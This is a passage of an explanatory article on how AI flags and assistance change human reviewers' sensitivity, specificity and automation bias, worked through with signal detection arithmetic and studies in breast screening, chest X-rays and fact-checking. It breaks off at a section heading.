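# How automated flags and AI assistance affect human reviewers under time pressure

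## What do sensitivity and specificity measure when a machine has flagged the work first?

In automated flagging, software marks an item, or a place in it, that may contain a fault, and a person then decides whether the fault is there. The person is the reviewer, the mark is a flag, and whatever the reviewer is looking for is the target. Flags are one kind of AI assistance, which also includes scores, suggested verdicts, written critiques and retrieved evidence. Two rates describe how well the reviewer does. Sensitivity is the share of items with a target that the reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of items without one that the reviewer passes.

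In breast screening, a typical case with images, a radiologist reads an X-ray on which software has outlined a cluster of bright specks, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The target is a cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers on testing such software, calls it computer-assisted detection. For text, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Some raters also saw output from an AI fact-checker: search results, quoted evidence, an explanation or a verdict, depending on the experiment. The target is a false claim. In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program, perhaps beside a machine-written comment that one line will crash on an empty file,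 and the target is a bug.

Developers also use human verdicts on text and code to train, evaluate and monitor AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI oversight still depends on human judgement, and that errors people make under time pressure can enter the system through training. A rater who approves a false claim rewards the model for making it. As outputs grow longer and harder to check, one response is to give raters AI help, but this does not guarantee a better team. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an AI critic of code, outperformed individual humans, while people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

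### Counting the four outcomes

When an item contains a target, the reviewer either reports it (a hit) or passes the item (a miss). When it contains none, a report is a false alarm and a pass is correct. The two rates follow from the counts:

- sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- specificity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false alarms)

Take 1,000 items, of which 50 contain a target. The share with a target, here 5%, is the prevalence. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% produces these counts:

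| | Reviewer reports a target | Reviewer passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 35 hits | 15 misses | 50 |
| No target | 95 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 reports (27%) are correct, even though the reviewer passes 90% of sound items. Sound items outnumber targets by so much that wrongly reporting 10% of them produces more false reports than correct ones. If half the items contained a target, the same reviewer would make 350 correct reports and 50 false ones, so 88% would be correct.

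Sensitivity is calculated only from items that contain a target, and specificity only from items that don't, so neither calculation depends on prevalence. Prevalence may still affect how reviewers behave, since people can grow less watchful when targets are rare. The FDA allows manufacturers to test readers on sets enriched with diseased cases, but warns that enrichment will probably make readers perform differently than they would in clinical practice.

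The counts also depend on a scoring rule. Jain and colleagues let raters call a sentence "Unsupported" or "Disputed" and counted both as "Inaccurate". They counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong whether or not the sentence was accurate. For images, the FDA wants manufacturers to decide in advance how closely a reader's mark must match the true location of the abnormality. Without a location rule, a programmer who rejects a change over a harmless line and misses the bug three lines further down is still counted as having detected the bug.

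### Skill and readiness to report

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity rises from 70% to 90% when flags are introduced. The reviewer may have become better at telling faulty items from sound ones, or may have started to report more items of both kinds. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that faulty items give the reviewer a stronger impression of a fault, on average, than sound items do, and that the reviewer reports an item whenever this impression exceeds a cut-off. The impressions from faulty and sound items overlap, so no cut-off avoids every error.

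Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", and for the criterion, c:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81, and c is −½(0.524 − 1.282), or about 0.38. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The value of c is positive when the reviewer leans towards passing items and negative when the reviewer leans towards reporting them.

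The next table keeps the same 1,000 items. Its first three rows change only the criterion, and its last row changes only d′.

| d′ | c | Sensitivity | Specificity | Targets caught (of 50) | False alarms | Reports that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0.38 | 70% | 90% | 35 | 95 | 27% | 89% |
| 1.81 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 41 | 174 | 19% | 82% |
| 1.81 | −0.38 | 90% | 70% | 45 | 285 | 14% | 71% |
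| 2.50 | 0.38 | 81% | 95% | 40 | 49 | 45% | 94% |

The third row matches an exercise on WISE's teaching page *Signal Detection*, where a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 again give a d′ of 1.81. From the first row to the third, the reviewer catches ten more targets but also raises 190 more false alarms, without learning anything new about any item. In the last row, both rates improve.

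A flag that falls on targets more often than on sound items carries information, and a reviewer who weighted it correctly would gain in d′. A flag may also just make the reviewer more willing to report a target. Sensitivity rises in both cases, so a study that reports sensitivity without specificity can't show which one happened. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. The remedy was to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

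In these formulas, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from faulty items and from sound items both follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. Testing it requires graded confidence ratings from reviewers, not just yes-or-no verdicts. Where the assumption fails, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved, so a small change in d′ after flags are introduced may be an artefact. Small samples are also a problem, because a reviewer who meets five targets in a session may well catch all five, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound items, before computing the rates.

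Researchers can also use graded ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Under the equal-variance assumption, a d′ of 1.81 corresponds to an area of about 0.90, which means that a reviewer shown one faulty and one sound item together would pick out the faulty one about nine times in ten.

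Psychophysicists, including Stanislaw and Todorov, use "sensitivity" to mean discriminability (d′), while in medicine it means the hit rate. A psychologist can therefore report unchanged sensitivity for a reviewer whose hit rate has risen from 70% to 90%. Here, "sensitivity" always has the medical meaning.

### What overall accuracy hides

The last column of the table above shows overall accuracy, which many studies report first. At 5% prevalence, a reviewer who passed every item without reading it would have an accuracy of 95%, higher than in any of the four rows.

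Real screening is more lopsided still. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 Swedish women at random to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Adding the cancers found at screening to those that surfaced before the next round gives roughly 8 per 1,000 women in the first group and 7 in the second. Overall accuracy then works out at about 98.4% against 98.3%. A gain of almost seven points in sensitivity all but vanishes, and a reader who recalled nobody would have scored above 99%. (The trial compared whole procedures, one of which involved 44% less reading, so the gain does not measure the effect of flags alone.)

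Sensitivity and specificity can hide something as well, because each averages over items on which the machine was right and items on which it was wrong. Let the machine in the 1,000-item example flag 40 of the 50 targets and put false flags on 95 of the 950 sound items. The other ten targets have missing flags. An unaided reviewer who does equally well on both groups of targets catches 28 of the 40 and 7 of the 10. With flags on the screen, the same reviewer might catch 33 of the 40 and 2 of the 10. The total is 35 both times and sensitivity stays at 70%, yet the chance of catching a target that the machine missed has fallen from 70% to 20%. In general,

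sensitivity = m × (share of flagged targets caught) + (1 − m) × (share of unflagged targets caught),

where m is the machine's own sensitivity. Specificity divides in the same way, into sound items with a false flag and sound items without one.

Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly deceptive AI answers and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, called Top-N, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order and each with a short rationale. When the most common answer among three raters was scored, overall accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 61.7% with it. The help raised accuracy by 7.3 points on items the model got right when tested separately, but lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong. The model was right on about 65% of the items, so the gain and the loss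 nearly cancelled.

Raters without help recognised the danger in detailed unsafe plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters with Top-N, but raters with Top-N were more accurate on safe plans. This lower sensitivity and higher specificity are consistent with a stricter criterion for calling a plan unsafe. The study did not establish that the help caused these differences, and candidate answers are a fuller kind of assistance than a flag. The figures are still a good reason to report results separately for correct machine output, false flags and missing flags.

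### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, or failing to look for a problem because the machine didn't flag one. Following wrong output is a commission error. It tends to lower specificity, because reviewers accept false flags. Missing a problem the machine didn't flag is an omission error, which tends to lower sensitivity. Commission errors can also lower sensitivity if the machine labels a faulty item as sound and the reviewer accepts the label.

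In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both forms in a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation for their errors.

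Over all 100 events, the aided students still gave more correct responses than the unaided students (88.7 against 83.7), so the aid helped on average but did harm where it failed. The evidence on omission errors is stronger than the evidence on commission errors, because both groups faced the same events that the aid failed to announce. The commission figure has no baseline, since students without the aid had no directives to follow.

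Over-reliance means accepting machine advice that is wrong. It is a broader term than automation bias because it can include a reviewer who had no other evidence to ignore. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting advice that is right. European law addresses the narrower idea, automation bias. Under the AI Act, designers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, explains that providers must also enable awareness of automation bias, but objects that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

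### Time limits, quotas and reading schedules

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement by European and North American radiology societies, says that rapid reading predisposes radiologists to omission errors. This is a professional judgement, and testing it requires a careful definition of "rapid".

A time limit restricts how long a reviewer may spend on one item. In Skitka's task, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and a student who had not responded by then had missed the event. A quota sets the number of items per hour or per shift, and the reviewer divides the time among them. In self-paced work, the reviewer decides when to stop, though pay may still reward haste. Shi and colleagues paid 15 dollars for a session they estimated at an hour, so a rater who finished sooner earned more per hour.

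Once a machine has flagged items, it matters whether the reviewer works under a time limit per item or a quota. Without assistance, raters in the study by Jain and colleagues averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 143 seconds. At that pace, the 1,000 items of the example take about 40 hours. If the reviewer has only 20 hours, a limit of 72 seconds per item treats flagged and unflagged items alike. A quota of 1,000 items in 20 hours lets the reviewer spend the full 143 seconds on each of the 135 flagged items, which leaves about 61 seconds for each of the other 865, including all ten targets that the machine missed. The effort of verification also favors the flagged items, because checking a flag often means looking at one place, whereas confirming that an unflagged item contains no target can mean reading all of it.

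A reading schedule is the rule that fixes which items people read, in what order and for how long, and when the flags appear. The main ones are these:

- In sequential reading the reviewer reaches a verdict unaided and only then sees the machine's output, an order that the FDA describes for "second reader" devices and that *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, imposes on its users.
- In concurrent reading the flags are available throughout.
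- In triage, one of three ways of fitting AI into screening that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* distinguishes, the machine's output decides which items get human attention, or how much of it.
- With the machine as independent second reader, in the variants that *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated, its verdict replaces a second radiologist's when it agrees with the first, and a second radiologist reads the case when it does not.
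- In an additional read, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* tried in live screening, senior radiologists look again at cases that their colleagues would pass and the AI tool would recall.

The schedule also determines what researchers can measure. In sequential reading, readers judge every item both before and after seeing the flag, so a study can count the hits the flag added and the correct passes it turned into false alarms. Concurrent reading produces only the aided verdict, so the unaided one has to come from a separate session. When the same readers see the same cases again, the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they do not answer from memory.

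## How much should a flag help, and why do reviewers gain less?

A flag changes the probability that an item contains a target, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, whatever the schedule. The machine in the running example flags 40 of the 50 targets and 95 of the 950 sound items, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Before any flag appears, each item has a 5% probability of containing a target. That probability rises to about 30% (40 in 135) for flagged items and falls to about 1.2% (10 in 865) for unflagged items.

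The same calculation is more useful in odds. At 5% prevalence, the odds of a target are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by the machine's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, giving 8 to 19. The absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22, giving about 1 to 86. A flag from this machine is strong evidence, but about seven in ten flagged items are still sound.

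### How far the criterion should move

A reviewer who also looks at the item has evidence of their own. The ideal way to combine the two is to accept a weaker impression of a fault when there is a flag and to demand a stronger one when there isn't. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to an experiment called *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the ideal criterion for a reviewer to whom misses and false alarms matter equally:

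c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Here p is the probability of a target once the reviewer knows whether there is a flag, and d′ is the reviewer's own discriminability. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the term in square brackets is divided by k.

The reviewer in the running example had a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion of 0.38. That criterion is ideal at 5% prevalence if a miss is about 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio stays the same, the criterion should fall to −0.77 for flagged items and rise to 1.21 for unflagged ones. The reviewer would then catch about 38 of the 40 flagged targets and 4 of the 10 unflagged ones, but would wrongly report 45% of the false flags and 2% of the unflagged sound items. Sensitivity would rise from 70% to 84% and specificity from 90% to 94%.

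Even under this ideal policy, the chance of catching a target that the machine missed falls from 70% to 38%. Such a drop therefore doesn't prove automation bias, and it is worth accepting if the reviewer gains enough on the flagged items. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 33 of the 40 flagged targets and 2 of the 10 others, which means they lost more on the unflagged targets and gained less on the flagged ones than they would have under the ideal policy.

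### The ceiling for a reviewer and a machine together

Many machines compute a score for each item and flag the items above a cut-off. A reviewer who saw the score itself could do better still. In log odds, independent pieces of evidence add up. Under the equal-variance model, the best total weights each signal by its own d′. The average totals for faulty and sound items then lie d′(human)² + d′(machine)² apart, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of that same sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

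d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(machine)²).

With 1.81 for the reviewer and 2.12 for the machine, the ceiling is about 2.8.

A yes/no flag helps less because it doesn't show how far the score was from the cut-off, so an item just above the cut-off looks the same as one far above it. The supplement quotes an approximation for the best result with a yes/no aid, which subtracts 0.3 × d′(human) × d′(machine) under the square root. It gives about 2.6 here, close to the 2.54 that follows from the criteria above. The approximation assumes that the machine's cut-off suits the team.

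| | d′ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Targets caught (of 50) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 1.81 | 70% | 90% | 35 | 95 |
| Machine alone | 2.12 | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 |
| Reviewer with flags, ideal use | 2.54 | 84% | 94% | 42 | 57 |
| Reviewer with scores, ideal use | 2.79 | 87% | 95% | 44 | 48 |

All of this assumes that the reviewer and the machine err independently. If the same odd-looking but harmless shadow misleads both, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When their errors have a correlation of r, the ceiling becomes √[(d′(human)² + d′(machine)² − 2r × d′(human) × d′(machine)) ÷ (1 − r²)]. A correlation of 0.3 lowers it from 2.79 to 2.45, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 2.29, not far above what the machine achieves alone.

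### People fall well short in the laboratory

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to these ceilings. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether pictures of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange, with a split of 52% to 48%. Each participant judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an automated aid. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and participants knew how accurate it was. Its answer appeared for one second before the picture, which stayed on the screen until the participant responded.

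The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. Their aided d′ would have been 0.65 to 0.75 higher if they had made ideal use of a yes/no verdict, and about 1.0 higher if they had made ideal use of a graded score. In the first experiment, the aid raised the hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%. If participants had ignored the pictures and copied the aid, their hit rate would have been about 93% and their false-alarm rate about 7%.

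Participants shifted their criterion in the right direction, but only by about 1.3 between the aid's two verdicts, when the ideal shift was between 2.6 and 2.8. It isn't clear what strategy they were using. Their aided d′ came closest to that of a model in which people defer to the aid at random on 93% of trials, but that model predicts much larger criterion shifts than those observed.

A richer signal did not help either. In two of the experiments the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence along with its verdict, and in the other it gave only the verdict, but the benefit did not detectably differ. Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* reports that changing how the aid presented its verdict made no difference to how much people depended on it. In practice, reviewers may therefore not gain the extra 0.25 of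 d′ predicted in the table above for scores over flags.

The shortfall also depends on the quality of the aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that the two better ones improved discrimination. According to the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), people come closer to ideal performance as the aid gets worse, but only because the ideal response to a poor aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which a reviewer has the most to gain from help.

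Judging coloured dots is very different from professional review, because participants can check the aid's answer only against a general impression, while reviewers can inspect what a flag marks on an X-ray or in code. However, the result does extend to at least one realistic image task. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found that performance was closest to the least efficient models.

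### Radiologists underweight the AI and double-count the image

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test with professionals. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for several conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The study used the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

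The AI's predictions matched the specialists' answers better than those of 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their distance from the specialists' answer by 4%.

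The average effect was roughly zero, but radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent and worse when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which the radiologist's final log odds are a weighted sum of the evidence from the AI and the radiologist's own log odds. An ideal reader gives both a weight of 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. At that weight, a flag in the running example would multiply the odds of a target by 1.7 instead of 8, raising the probability from 5% to about 8% instead of 30%.

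Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot by itself explain why the AI made some readings worse. A reader who weighs their own evidence properly but moves too little towards the AI still moves in the right direction, so an ideal reader would also have changed any verdict that this reader changes. The harm comes from the radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

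Suppose that a fifth of patients have a certain condition, and that a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 50%. The AI analyses the same image and gives 40%. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the AI's more cautious reading of it may be a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent raises it instead, because 40% is above the base rate of 20%. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, where an ideal reader would have lowered them. According to the model, the assumption of independence pointed them in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. Raising estimates for doubtful cases would tend to lower specificity, while the improvement in cases where the AI was confident that the condition was absent would tend to raise it.

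The lack of an average benefit is the more robust finding, and it held under several other definitions of the correct answer. The weights depend on a statistical model that the researchers had not preregistered, and they vary between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that gave probabilities without marking locations on the image. The experiment had no explicit time limit, so it cannot show whether a deadline would make radiologists rely on the AI more.

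### An AI label can lower the weight of good evidence

Radiologists may discount an AI because they doubt its accuracy, or because it is an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, separated these explanations in a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, which was either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick, a routine urine test. The two signals were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

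This is good evidence that the source of a signal matters apart from its accuracy. It is weaker evidence of a prejudice against AI, because physicians use dipsticks all the time and might have been just as cautious about an unfamiliar laboratory test. Physicians who did use the AI made two errors that the calculations above help to explain. They ignored the difference in how informative positive and negative signals were. (In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds by 8, while its absence divides them by only 4.5.) They also double-counted when they saw the AI together with a redundant signal, as the radiologists had done. These errors mattered in practice because the AI signal led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

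### Fact-checkers trust themselves too much

Under-response seems to have a different source when people review text. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a two-stage study of fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 paid online participants each judged 30 short statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Beside each statement they saw a probability that it was true, from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct verdict.

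People assisted by GPT-4o were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). Two opposite effects again nearly cancelled out. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a coin flip, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer.

In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. Accuracy was 68.9% without the AI's probabilities and 72.3% with them, so AI assistance did help on average in this task. The best arrangement, at 74.9%, let the AI decide the statements on which it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its probabilities. Accuracy was almost as high, at 74.7%, when people judged the remaining statements without the probabilities, so nearly all of the gain came from dividing the work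 rather than from people combining the AI's evidence with their own.

The fact-checkers were overconfident. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 percentage points to accuracy, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. On the scale used for the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. Both groups favoured their own evidence over the AI's, the radiologists mainly because they discounted the AI and the fact-checkers mainly because they overrated their own evidence.

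Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the estimation method. The choice of remedy depends on the explanation, because telling the fact-checkers more about how good the AI is would address the smaller of their two errors.

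### Less effort and too little trust at the same time

The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Part of the difference could be because the AI tends to be confident about easy statements. The second stage accounted for this by comparing similar statements with and without the AI's probabilities showing. Seeing the probability cut the time by 7.0 seconds when it was above 75%, by 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%, and by about one second in between. People also consulted outside sources less often.

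People can search less because of the AI's advice and then fail to follow it, since they decide separately how much evidence to gather and how much weight to give it. If the AI rates a statement as 95% likely to be true, a search will probably not change the verdict, so even an ideal reviewer would spend less time searching. But an ideal reviewer who had searched less would also give their own impression less weight and follow the AI more closely. The participants did not make that adjustment, and they were especially overconfident when they reported using no outside sources.

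Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, and that the AI gives odds of 9 to 1 that a statement is true. After a quick look, the reviewer's own impression favours false by 5 to 1. Combining the two correctly gives odds of 9 to 5 in favour, or a 64% probability that the statement is true. A reviewer who gives the AI's odds a weight of 0.8 and their own impression a weight of 1.6 arrives at 31% and calls the statement false. The reviewer searched less because the AI was confident, then overruled it on a hasty impression. Skitka's students may have done something similar in the flight task, since they underestimated their aid's reliability and still missed events that it failed to announce.

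In the fact-checking experiment, the lost effort did only modest damage. The chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 points among statements that the AI rated below 25%, and by 0.1 points over all statements. These averages may understate the problem when a flag is missing. Most statements that the AI rated above 75% were true, so the average for that group is a poor measure of the effect on the few false ones, which only a careful human check would catch. Time is also a crude measure of search, and for images eye-tracking can show more directly what a reader did not look at.

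When people respond too little to an AI's output, they lose more accuracy as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their participants' behaviour in 2024 with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol using web search, a frontier model of mid-2026. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Sol alone agreed with the database's labels 86.4% of the time, and the researchers predict that people who saw its probabilities would reach only 83.0%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 74.1% for assisted people and 73.3% for the AI alone. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

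## What do flags do to people reading images?

People who read medical images tend to decide better with an AI when its output is right and worse when it is wrong. How much worse depends on the kind of mistake. In the test that separates the kinds most clearly, breast-screening readers overlooked many more cancers when an AI had failed to mark them, but they did not raise more false alarms when it flagged healthy tissue.

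### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. Readers saw every mark with a score of 10 or more. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 cases that had one and put false flags on 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

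On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 cases with false flags, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The rise in specificity is surprising, because a reader who followed the AI would have accepted more false flags. The scores may explain it, if a reader who is already worried about a shadow finds a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, reproduces a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious region unaided. The AI put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked anything.

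Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to report anything in the second round. If the medians came from a single reader, the criterion, which measures this reluctance, would have risen from about −0.7 without the AI to 0 with it, which fits both changes. All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. The 26 correctly marked cancers can be used to check whether readers had become stricter overall, because they would then have caught fewer of those as well.

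The unaided results also show that the same cases were hard for both the AI and the readers. On these 28 mammograms, the readers wrongly reported 79% of the healthy cases and correctly reported 71% of the cancers, which is worse than chance at telling the two apart. This correlation between human and machine errors limits how well a team of the two can perform.

Even if the AI caused the whole drop in sensitivity, that would not prove automation bias, since the ideal reviewer in the running example loses almost exactly as much sensitivity on the targets that the machine missed. For that reviewer, though, the absence of a flag is good evidence that there is no target. In this test set it was no evidence that a case was healthy, because the AI flagged 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy cases. Readers who trusted the AI as much as it might deserve in ordinary screening were bound to do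 badly.

The test set also exaggerates the effect of missing flags on total sensitivity. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in it, so a loss of 32 points on those cases lowers the total by about 11 points. With an AI that misses 10% of cancers, the same loss would lower the total by about 3 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would make up for it. But one reason to keep a human reader is to catch the cancers the AI misses, and sensitivity on those would still be 32 points lower.

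*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limits that the researchers acknowledged. The study used a single vendor's software, included few healthy cases without flags, and tested readers who had little experience of AI. It isn't clear in which direction this inexperience would change the result. With more experience, readers might learn where the software fails, but Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warns that readers accustomed to good performance may not notice when an update makes the system worse.

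### Where readers look

A reader can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. Eye tracking can help separate the two by recording fixations, the brief pauses the eye makes on one spot. In the Nottingham-led study by Taib and colleagues, readers made 0.44 fixations a second on the cancers the AI missed when they used the AI, and 0.47 when they didn't. Over a reading of 25 seconds, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12.

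Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The drop in fixations is consistent with that, but it was only about one in twelve, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Either the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer, or readers often looked at the cancer and did not report it. Telling these apart requires a record of whether each reader's eyes reached the lesion, which an average fixation rate does not provide.

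On false-flag cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which the researchers interpreted as a quicker, more superficial check of the marks. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports them for false flags.) The readers had higher specificity on these cases, so a quick look was apparently enough for them to dismiss some of the marks.

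According to Hall, the researchers found that correct AI output did not alter fixations. This contrast with incorrect output is hard to interpret when there is no flag, because a reader who sees an unmarked mammogram cannot know whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the lack of a mark makes readers search less, it should do so in both situations. The study had only six healthy cases that the AI left unmarked, so it had little chance of detecting the effect in them.

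Flags also took time. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of the difference may be because the breasts with more marks were more complicated to read, but a reader with a quota would still have less time for other cases.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists with AI support performed better, looked longer at regions that contained lesions, and covered less of the rest of the breast. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Hall (2025) reports that the area under the ROC curve was 4% higher with the AI, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ detectably. The area can rise when readers rank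 cases better, even if few of their decisions about whether to recall a woman change.

Since total reading time stayed about the same, the extra attention to lesions seems to have come from elsewhere in the image. That is a sensible use of time if the AI marks most cancers, but the reader may miss a cancer that the AI didn't mark in a part of the breast the reader now skips. In a statement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers argued that the risk is low because AI now matches radiologists in several studies and should rarely mislead them. But she warned that over-reliance could cause missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

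### Suggested verdicts are harder to set aside than marks

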